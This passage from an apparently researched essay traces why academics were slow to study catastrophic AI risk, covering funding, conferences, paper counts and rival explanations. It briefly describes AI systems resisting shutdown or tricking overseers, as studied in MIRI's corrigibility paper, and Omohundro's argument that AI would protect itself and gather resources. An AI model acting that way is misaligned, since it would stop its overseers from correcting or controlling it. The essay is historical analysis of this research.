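In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued more generally that promises like Kurzweil's and Hans Moravec's won funding and prestige for robotics and AI. In an earlier article, quoted in Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Geraci described the promised future as a "fantastic paradise in which robotics and AI improve mankind and the world".

DeepMind fits this argument well, since Hassabis went to a conference full of such promises to find an investor who believed them. Public funding fits it less well. The NSF division's budget grew by about 9% a year over 21 years, and AI Impacts describes the growth as fairly even. If Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller had led the government to spend more, the budget should have jumped at some point afterward. This is a rough test, because the NSF is only one agency and its budget depends on many things besides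 books. But Legg's history of the field also counts against a simple version of Geraci's claim, since funders cut AI's money in the 1970s because researchers had promised too much.

Geraci was also writing about money for building intelligent machines. A donor who expects those machines to bring paradise has good reason to fund work that would bring it sooner, and little reason to fund a search for problems. Thiel funded both, but he may have been unusual. Promises of paradise could have brought money to AI development while doing nothing for people who studied its risks, or while making them look like spoilsports.

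### Elon Musk's ten million dollars

Musk had spoken in the Puerto Rico session on the intelligence explosion, and at the end of the conference he announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. The institute used it to set up a grant competition for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk was worried about superintelligence, but his gift paid for work that applicants could describe in much milder terms. According to the institute's review of 2015 (Conn, 2015), 37 teams shared about $7 million in the first round.

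Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to GiveWell and effective altruism. It had planned to contribute if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and after the first round of applications it decided that some would. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI risk. If that is right, a computer scientist who wanted to study the subject before 2015 had no obvious place to apply for funding, whatever colleagues thought of the idea.

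The winners were a mixed group. Manuela Veloso, a well-known professor at Carnegie Mellon University, got money to make AI systems explain their decisions to people, and another project was about keeping weapons under human control. Benja Fallenstein got money to study how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human values. Fallenstein worked at MIRI, which had been struggling to get academics' attention four years earlier.

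In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised that many of the projects funded two years earlier ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. Even so, by the Future of Life Institute's count, the grant winners had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. AI Impacts estimated that spending on AI safety doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to $6.6 million in 2016, when more than fifty organisations had some programme on it.

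The gift and the publicity may also have drawn in some public money. An NSF programme director, Hector Munoz-Avila, contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy understood that he did so partly because of the Puerto Rico open letter. Russell then argued for including language like the Future of Life Institute's in an NSF call for proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. The NSF later set up a programme specifically for AI safety. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on what government agencies fund than it had thought. Embarrassment about the subject evidently did not deter Munoz-Avila, though the letter he had seen did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

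### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave grants to MIRI and to Russell, who was starting the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It later gave more to each, as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) record.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Source |
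|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute competition | $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | Russell's centre | $5,555,550 over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Russell's centre | $11,955,246 over five years | Good Ventures |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's new centre about eleven times as much as it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, partly because of Russell's reputation. It said that he was well regarded throughout the field and seemed more focused on AI risk than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as a normal part of computer science. Russell already had $280,000 from the US military's research agency and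 about $1.5 million over ten years from Britain's Leverhulme Trust, among other grants. But Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder that would soon consider giving the new centre a substantial sum.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a smaller grant mostly because of the quality of MIRI's research. It had asked technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess some of MIRI's recent work, and concluded that the output was about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year. Funders are supposed to judge research quality, so this was not a penalty for studying AI risk.

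But the same page contains the clearest statement by any funder that an association put researchers off. Open Philanthropy believed that the way MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". Its staff and advisers knew many such researchers, so were well placed to hear about this, but they gave no names or numbers. MIRI had dropped the word "Singularity" from its name more than three years earlier. Open Philanthropy complained about undiplomatic writing and some unprofessional behaviour, and did not mention Kurzweil.

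Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI's difficulty in raising money as a reason to support it. It thought MIRI was likely to get less from "traditional sources" than most other research it could fund, so a grant would make more difference. A bad reputation could therefore attract a donor like Open Philanthropy, which was looking for good work that nobody else would fund. It had also attracted Thiel, because he liked a bet that others wouldn't take.

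### The money in 2025 and 2026

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until that year, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. That is more than a hundred times what MIRI and Bostrom's institute spent in 2014. The Future of Life Institute, once an all-volunteer organisation, took in $21.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

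Most of the donors are still private, and most were already worried about AI. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reported that US federal agencies had a "limited appetite" for research on making AI act according to human values. As a result, most organisations in the field turned to donors who feared what AI might do, very often ones with ties to effective altruism. By the end of April 2026, MIRI had received $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly ten times as much as from Thiel's foundation. Another $5.4 million came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* adds that an anonymous Ethereum investor gave at least $500,000 in 2026.

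Thiel's foundation had stopped giving to MIRI by the end of 2015. AI risk research thus continued without depending on Singularity enthusiasts, but it did not become a normal academic field funded by government grants. Either mainstream funders were wary of something besides the Singularity, or the habits formed in those years have long persisted.

### Proposals that nobody wrote

You can't tell from a list of grants whether funders avoided a subject, because the list leaves out rejected proposals and researchers who never applied. If a research council made no grants for work on AI risk in ten years, its reviewers might have dismissed good proposals as ridiculous, or they might have rightly turned down bad ones. Or perhaps nobody applied, either because researchers expected ridicule or because they preferred to study something else.

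The Future of Life Institute's competition is the exception, because it published the number of applicants. Nearly 300 applied and about one in eight succeeded. An application is a better test of private interest than a published paper, since colleagues elsewhere may never hear about a failed one. The number of applicants suggests that by 2015 quite a few researchers were willing to work on projects labelled beneficial AI once someone offered to pay.

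The 300 applicants had not necessarily all wanted to study human extinction before the competition. It also covered law, economics and weapons, and some applicants complained that they couldn't tell which kinds of research were eligible. Some strong applicants, including people at leading institutions, withdrew between the two rounds, and deep learning ended up under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that the reasons were long application forms and small budgets. Fear of embarrassment is another possible reason, but Open Philanthropy never got to ask the people who withdrew.

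How researchers labeled their work makes it even harder to compare the years before and after 2015. When AI risk was ridiculed and unfunded, researchers who cared about it had reason to call their projects "verification" and avoid mentioning superintelligence. Once funding for safety arrived, it gave people who cared only about verification a reason to call their work safety. Open Philanthropy's staff became more worried about this after the competition, when they suspected that some proposals used the new language for work the applicants would have done anyway. AI Impacts tried to count only people who explicitly thought of themselves as working on AI safety, so its figures may leave out some early work and include some later work that had only been relabeled. That would exaggerate the growth after 2014.

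## What do citations, journals and conference programmes show?

Lists of publications show where work on catastrophic AI risk has appeared, and roughly when the main AI conferences began accepting it. Like lists of grants, they leave out rejected and unsubmitted work.

### Where the work appeared before 2014

In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, Brundage noted that earlier writing on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes or journalistic books. His example of a conference paper was Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro published it at the first conference on AGI, a meeting for people who wanted to build human-level machines. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent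 Machines* (Waser, 2010) appeared in the same conference series and proposed giving a machine one fixed overall goal, with something like emotions underneath to keep its behaviour roughly correct.

Brundage's example of an edited volume was *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 book that reprinted the AAAI panel's report. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* also published a symposium on Chalmers's article, and the Singularity Institute published its own reports.

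Two of the most academic places to write about AI risk around 2012 were therefore built around the word "Singularity". An academic who found the word embarrassing had few other places to write. The AGI conferences mostly didn't use it, but Legg thought AGI was close to taboo as well. Philosophers had more freedom. Transformer credits a 2003 philosophy paper by Bostrom with popularising the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything else to do it.

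Chalmers's article *The Singularity* has 427 citations in the database SciVal, which is a lot for a philosophy article. But the total is little help in judging academics' willingness to study AI risk, because a philosopher's citation from 2011 counts the same as a computer scientist's from 2024, and a critic's the same as a supporter's.

Yearly citation counts for Good's 1965 paper, Omohundro, Chalmers and Bostrom would be more useful, especially if compared with one another, because citations of all four have probably risen as interest in AI has grown. If authors writing about the intelligence explosion were avoiding the Singularity, they should have switched to Bostrom after 2014 and cited Chalmers less often than before. But they might also have done so because Bostrom's book was newer and much longer.

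### Getting into the main conferences

AAAI, AI's main scientific society, held a symposium on the subject before the Puerto Rico conference. It was one of the society's spring symposia at Stanford in March 2014 and was called *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems & Self-Improvement*, with Mark Waser as the contact. AAAI's list of its papers includes "The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion" and "Evaluation Schemes for Safe AGIs". The organisers asked authors to leave out one subject, phenomenal consciousness (what experience feels like from the inside), but did not exclude the intelligence explosion.

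The following January, AAAI's annual conference in Austin had a workshop on ethics. Toby Walsh edited its papers as *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Walsh, 2015). AAAI's list includes work on the future of jobs, a paper on teaching AI ethics with science fiction, and "Friendly Artificial Intelligence: The Physics Challenge".

MIRI contributed a paper called "Corrigibility" to a mainstream AI conference in 2015, 45 years after Good had worried about off switches. *New paper* (2014) defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The researchers wanted a system that would shut down when somebody pressed a button, would have no reason to stop people from pressing it or trick them into pressing it, and would pass the same behaviour on to any new system it built. None of the designs they tried met every requirement. MIRI had posted the paper in October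 2014, so the Puerto Rico letter cannot have prompted it.

NeurIPS, then called NIPS, followed on 10 December 2015 with a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society. Imperial College London's announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), emphasised privacy, military robots, employment and liability. But one of the three panels was about when general AI might arrive, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). The speakers included Legg, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel.

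The organisers justified the symposium by writing that researchers had to "engage with public discourse so as not to become the victim of it", as had happened to genetic engineering. The AAAI panel had also worried in 2009 about how the public saw the field, and some of its members had suggested that scientists reassure people. In 2015 the organisers treated the same worry as a reason to discuss the risks in public. *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016), a blog post about the planning, recounts that the NIPS committee had revived symposia so that big topics such as deep learning would not take over the conference. The committee chose this symposium as one of three, and attendees received it warmly.

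Calls for papers are the closest thing to a public statement of what organisers would accept, and they differed considerably. The organisers of AAAI's second ethics workshop, in February 2016, invited papers on "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity". They noted an "increasing appetite" for such discussions both inside and outside AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016).

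The organisers of a workshop at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, used much milder language that June. Their call for papers, Steinhardt (2016), *CfP*, asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well so far will keep working in new situations. Its examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants. Two of the six organisers worked at MIRI, but the call does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

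The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" moved to NIPS in December 2016 and returned to ICML in 2017. The abstract on NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* says the workshop aimed to strengthen "reliability engineering for machine learning systems". CSER, Price's centre at Cambridge, co-sponsored the December event and described it in terms of safety. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counted 29 papers in "AI safety" and said that workshops like this "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". The Future of Life Institute also reported that the workshop had covered long-term problems.

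The organisers may have chosen the milder name to avoid putting anyone off. They may also have thought "reliability" was the right technical term, since a machine that behaves well in training and badly afterwards is dangerous whether it drives a car or runs the world. By 2019 organisers no longer saw a need for such a neutral name, and a workshop at ICLR, the third big machine-learning conference, was called *SafeML ICLR 2019*.

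Getting into a workshop is a fairly modest form of acceptance, because workshop organisers choose the papers themselves and sympathetic organisers can take work that the conference's ordinary reviewers would reject. But the conference has to approve the workshop, and by 2016 AAAI, ICML and NIPS had all approved workshops on AI safety. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) reports that AI safety still had no conference of its own but that its workshops and panels had become "a regular fixture" at all three. The paper also traces the field partly to old concerns about a "technological singularity", and does not seem to present the connection as discrediting.

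### Counting papers

Anyone who counts safety papers also has to count AI papers as a whole. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 AI papers are about safety. If safety papers then grow fivefold while all AI papers triple, 50 out of 3,000 will be about safety. The number of safety papers will have grown by 400%, but their share will have risen by only two thirds, from 1% to 1.67%.

AI conferences have grown much faster than this. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about nineteen times as many in 2025. A subject could therefore have had about nineteen times as many papers at ICLR in 2025 as in 2017 without making up a larger share of the conference.

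*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, has the longest data series for the main conferences. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The 2026 figures do not include NeurIPS.

| Year | Share about safety | Number about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
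| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The most surprising figure is the nine papers in 2019. MIRI had dropped "Singularity" from its name six years earlier, the famous researchers had signed the Puerto Rico letter four years earlier, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was three years old. If embarrassment about the word had been the main thing keeping safety out of these conferences, there should have been many more papers by then. The big jump came between 2023 and 2024, long after most people had stopped using the word.

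This argument calls for some caution. Doctoral students take years to train, so changes in 2015 would not have had their full effect by 2019. The numbers are also so small that three misclassified papers would change the 2019 share by a third. Some of the work went to workshops, and by CSER's count a single workshop in 2016 had more than three times as many safety papers as the three main programmes had in 2019. A language model given only abstracts will also miss a paper whose author worried about extinction but wrote about reliability.

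Silva (2026) found much the same pattern in *Whose Safety?*, a study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics and society. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over that period, so the share of papers on safety rose about thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. In 2025, safety overtook AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

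Silva's main concern is that safety researchers ignore racism, but the study's data also bear on catastrophic risk. Most safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. That is about one in every 2,500 papers at the ten conferences. More papers were surely written with catastrophe in mind, because many people study interpretability for that reason. Still, a conference can accept safety papers and publish very few that are openly about losing control of AI.

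The growth has come mostly from outside the groups that warned about AI risk. The LessWrong post found links to known safety organisations or funders for five of the nine safety papers at these conferences in 2019, but for only 150 of 954 in 2026. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, which is too few to change this conclusion.

Safety papers are no longer confined to specialist meetings. In Silva's sample, 97% appeared at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences and only 63 papers at the three ethics conferences. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83% of collaborations on papers stayed within safety or within ethics. Distrust between the two groups may contribute to this split, but people also tend to write with colleagues who use the same methods.

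The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University used a wider definition, trying to include everything "in the ballpark" of safety, and searched far beyond the big conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. These articles had 28 citations on average, against 16 for AI articles in general, so other researchers were not shunning them. However, most were probably about ordinary reliability and security. The ten most productive organisations in ETO's *AI safety*, a table for 2019 to 2024, are all universities, research academies and large companies. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal or agreed definition to settle what belongs in the count.

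These series all begin in 2018 or later. They are good evidence that AI safety is now a normal subject for a conference paper, but they do not cover the years when academics were most likely to connect AI safety with Kurzweil.

### People who never submitted

Many people who worked on AI risk did not submit anything to journals, so a thin journal record need not mean that editors were hostile. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) recounts conversations David Krueger had with safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies. When he urged them to publish at machine-learning conferences, they replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

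Nobody in Krueger's account complains that reviewers rejected a paper because of its subject. He called the account a brief, stylised version of a few conversations, so it is hardly a survey. Still, somebody would probably have mentioned hostile reviewers if they had been the main problem.

Krueger also offered the cynical explanation that not publishing creates a "moat" around your research. People who want to work on the subject have to talk to you, and nobody with more skill and experience turns up to demolish your work. Several readers disagreed. One thought it much more likely that people exaggerated the drawbacks of academic publishing because it was boring and frustrating. Another, who worked partly on neuroscience, had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the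 time on journals. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Publish or perish*, a former neuroscientist praised the forum because comments arrive much faster than referees' reports. Another reader blamed Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia", which he thought had spread to people who had nothing to do with MIRI.

The discussion mentioned rejections only by arXiv, the online archive where most AI researchers post papers before review. One reader had the impression that its moderators did not want forum posts. Others replied that people had converted the rejected posts into papers as fast as possible, and that arXiv had accepted other papers that clearly came from the same community. One man who had worked on two of the accepted papers said that he and his co-authors had substantially rewritten and expanded both before submitting them. The dispute seems to have been more about effort and format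 than about the subject.

Speed matters to people who expect very powerful AI soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". But this reason applies much better to 2025 than to 2005, when hardly anyone thought a few months' delay would matter. A commenter under Transformer's article objected that most scholars at MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, do publish at main conferences.

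*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, helps explain how a field could manage without journals. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction imagines a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and gets a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

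Academics need journals for readers, criticism and the publication record that leads to a job. In this community, people could get readers and criticism from a forum, recognition from a prize, and a salary from a donor who already believed in the cause, so journals had little left to provide. Ahmed and colleagues were describing the field after it had become well funded, but LessWrong and the Singularity Institute had offered the same things on a smaller scale years before.

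People can still choose not to submit because of stigma. Somebody who expects ridicule from referees may well say, and even believe, that they are too busy. Not submitting can also make the stigma worse. Krueger, quoted in Transformer, wrote that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to think its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident. An academic who looked in the journals for better work would have found little, partly because the people who could have written it were posting on the forum.

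### Telling refusal from choice

Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that researchers wrote fifty papers on AI risk in the 2000s and journals published five. If the researchers submitted all fifty, editors accepted 10%, well below the 20 to 30% that the big machine-learning conferences accept today. If they submitted only ten, editors accepted half, and the obstacle was that researchers didn't submit the other forty. The published record is identical in both cases, so a historian would need to know how many papers researchers submitted to tell the two apart.

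Acceptance rates alone would not show whether reviewers penalised the subject. A low rate might mean only that the papers were weak, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought of some of MIRI's work. A normal rate could hide a penalty if authors expected hostility and sent only their best papers, or removed everything about superintelligence before submitting. The referees' reasons would be more informative, especially if some referees dismissed the subject without faulting the argument.

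For recent years, a researcher could compare what referees wrote about safety papers and about other papers of similar quality, because ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. A researcher could also ask a sample of machine learning authors to referee a paper. Vael Gates and Collin Burns recruited a similar sample for a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022), picking authors at random from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and having them rate introductions to AI safety.

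For the 2000s, the evidence would have to come from editors' files and authors' old emails. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the Singularity Institute's ideas into academic journals around 2011. If they kept their rejection letters, even a dozen would be better evidence of editors' reasons than any count of published papers.

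## What else could explain academic reluctance?

One way to judge the Singularity explanation without referees' letters from the 2000s is to compare it with other explanations. Academics may have thought the arguments for catastrophic AI risk were weak or the danger was remote, or they may not have known how to study it. AI researchers had learned from past failures not to talk about human-level machines, and some feared that warnings would cost them funding or bring regulation. Films had made the subject look silly, and its best-known advocates had few credentials.

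Each of these could explain why so few academics worked on AI risk before 2014, but the other evidence we should expect to find depends on which are true.

| If the main obstacle was... | we should find that... |
|---|---|
| the word "Singularity" | a new name helps before the machines improve |
| weak arguments or a remote danger | opinion changes as the machines improve, and critics can say what is wrong with the arguments |
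| the lack of a research problem | people start work once somebody offers them one |
| earlier failed promises | the reluctance is older than Kurzweil's books and extends to hopeful predictions |
| fear of losing funding or of regulation | researchers are more open in private than in public |
| films | the ridicule is about robots and survives a change of name |
| the advocates' lack of credentials | the same argument does better when an eminent AI researcher makes it |

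The conference figures are relevant to the first two rows of the table. The big jump in safety papers came more than ten years after MIRI dropped "Singularity" from its name, but soon after ChatGPT showed how much language models could do. This timing fits the idea that AI risk seemed remote much better than the idea that the word "singularity" put academics off. It isn't a clean test, because funding for safety research grew over the same years, and a researcher could have had several reasons for avoiding the field.

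### Two decades of silence

AI's early promises led to funding cuts that people in the field call "AI winters". In a history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) put the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and another 32% expected them within fifty. By then, the US government had already cancelled its support for machine translation after a discouraging report in 1966. The British government stopped funding AI research at all but two universities after another discouraging report, by James Lighthill, in 1973.

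Experts then mostly stopped predicting human-level AI in print. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, who later chaired a subgroup of the AAAI panel. Contractors working with MIRI compiled the collection, and Muehlhauser warned that people with different contacts might have found other forecasts. Still, the gap supports Legg's account of a taboo older than Kurzweil's books.

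Drew McDermott, who later criticised Chalmers's argument, had worried about AI's reputation for most of his career. In 1976 he wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems, he moderated the panel of senior researchers that introduced the term "AI winter". He urged his colleagues to prevent one by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

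Journalists had also given AI researchers reasons to be careful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also claimed that a robot called Shakey could travel around the moon for months without instructions, though according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor.

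Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, used this history in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to explain why his colleagues were reluctant to discuss superintelligence. He wrote that AI researchers had fought hard for scientific respect and wanted to avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. He mentioned the "technological singularity" only as another name for an intelligence explosion, and did not blame the word or Kurzweil.

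But the winters may have made the Singularity association worse, because other people went on making forecasts while experts kept quiet. Muehlhauser traced 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of whom discussed transhumanism and the singularity on mailing lists. Anyone curious about human-level AI in 2000 would have found far more futurists than professors discussing it, and might have concluded that the subject wasn't serious. It would be very hard to measure how much this added to the taboo.

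### Asking the experts

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had at first assumed experts had good reasons for ignoring the risk and weren't bothering to explain them. His best guess was that their unstated argument relied on the difference between a tool and an agent. A route planner is a tool because it suggests a road and leaves the driving to you, whereas an agent carries out its own plans. If people mostly built tools, many of MIRI's scenarios would never arise.

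In 2014 Open Philanthropy, then a project within GiveWell, began asking AI researchers about this. Tom Mitchell, who had been on the AAAI panel, thought very advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) summarises his view that computer viruses and privacy were more serious problems. He still thought it made sense for AI researchers to give the risk a little thought.

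Tom Dietterich, another member of the panel, saw no evidence that a Singularity-like chain reaction was likely. His experience building AI systems may help explain his doubt. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he had worked on a learning assistant called CALO, which could run for only about a week before it filled its disks.

Neither man treated the question as ridiculous, and both gave reasons that had nothing to do with reputation. We would expect responses like theirs if remoteness were the whole explanation. But not every expert thought human-level AI was remote. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Many respondents gave at least a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years, and respondents expected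 superintelligence less than thirty years after that. People who answer such questionnaires may be unusually interested in the subject, but a 10% chance within a decade is still not a reason to ignore the possibility.

Open Philanthropy's staff also went to the Puerto Rico conference and read critics' responses to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), they said they had looked hard for sophisticated arguments that the risk wasn't worth preparing for, but found the arguments largely unconvincing. Many critics attacked a scenario in which an AI becomes conscious and develops nasty emotions, while the real worry was an AI that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

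Karnofsky gives a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got the impression from friends in AI that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk or afraid that discussing it would make them seem unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Many of the points in Bostrom's book were apparently new to them, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the question mixed technical and social problems that didn't belong to any branch of computer science.

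This is good evidence against the idea that AI researchers had studied the argument and rejected it, since people can't reject an argument they haven't come across. It also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve stigma or scepticism. Academics usually work on problems that their own field recognises, and perhaps no field considered this risk its responsibility. If this was the obstacle, grants and new research centres should have brought people in quickly, and the Future of Life Institute's first competition did attract requests for nearly $100 million.

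Karnofsky was surprised by how well people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because he thought its message was very similar to MIRI's. MIRI's reputation could explain why the book was received better than MIRI's own work. But Bostrom's Oxford post could also explain it, as could the fact that he put the case more carefully, in Karnofsky's opinion, and published when deep learning was already making progress.

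Open Philanthropy's reasoning about the Puerto Rico open letter was weaker. It said that if the signatories did support research on loss of control, this was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, experts weren't paying attention, which was also a reason for concern. The letter could therefore hardly have counted against the risk. Open Philanthropy also described its overview as shallow, and much of what it learned about AI researchers' attitudes came from Karnofsky's friends.

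### No experiment to run

In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell told Open Philanthropy about several obstacles to academic work on AI risk, including science fiction, defensiveness about AI and the time that researchers would lose from other projects. He thought the key obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to create one, and expected them to need a few more years to publish it and get useful results. He thought government funding was unlikely until then.

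Conitzer saw the same difficulty at AAAI's 2016 conference in Phoenix, where Bostrom gave a talk. In a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughs when he said the talk was blissfully free of data, though he quickly admitted that this was in the nature of the problem. Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. The same lack of evidence led to both the laughter, which slightly lowered esteem for Bostrom, and Dietterich's question, which was the one a scientist ought to ask.

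Conitzer's own choice of research is better evidence than the laughter. He had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and thought that those who knew most about AI "cannot be complacent", so embarrassment evidently wasn't stopping him from studying AI risk. But he chose to study how an AI should make ethical decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do when somebody is likely to die whatever it does. He explained that AI researchers didn't yet know how to address superintelligence usefully. The success of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published a few weeks after his article, also fits this explanation.

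However, a subject can lack research problems because nobody respectable is looking for them. MIRI's paper on corrigibility didn't require experiments on a superintelligence, and Good had worried about off switches in 1970, so a computer scientist could have defined the problem in 2000. If stigma kept computer scientists away, it also helped cause the shortage of problems that later looked like an explanation unrelated to stigma. Russell had tried to get researchers talking in the late 1990s, at a workshop called "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most people in the field weren't interested in AI's long-term effects.

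### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

If Karnofsky was right that most AI researchers hadn't come across the arguments, those who know them should be more worried. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

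Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Each then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Russell. The fourth, which Field used as a baseline, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

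Most participants knew little about safety research. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is roughly Omohundro's argument about AI systems protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The participants who knew least about the concept were the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of participants who knew this idea well thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

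Field suggested that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in the belief. Safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation, since they know the terms from work and often chose that work because they were worried. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because people who think a subject is silly don't usually read about it.

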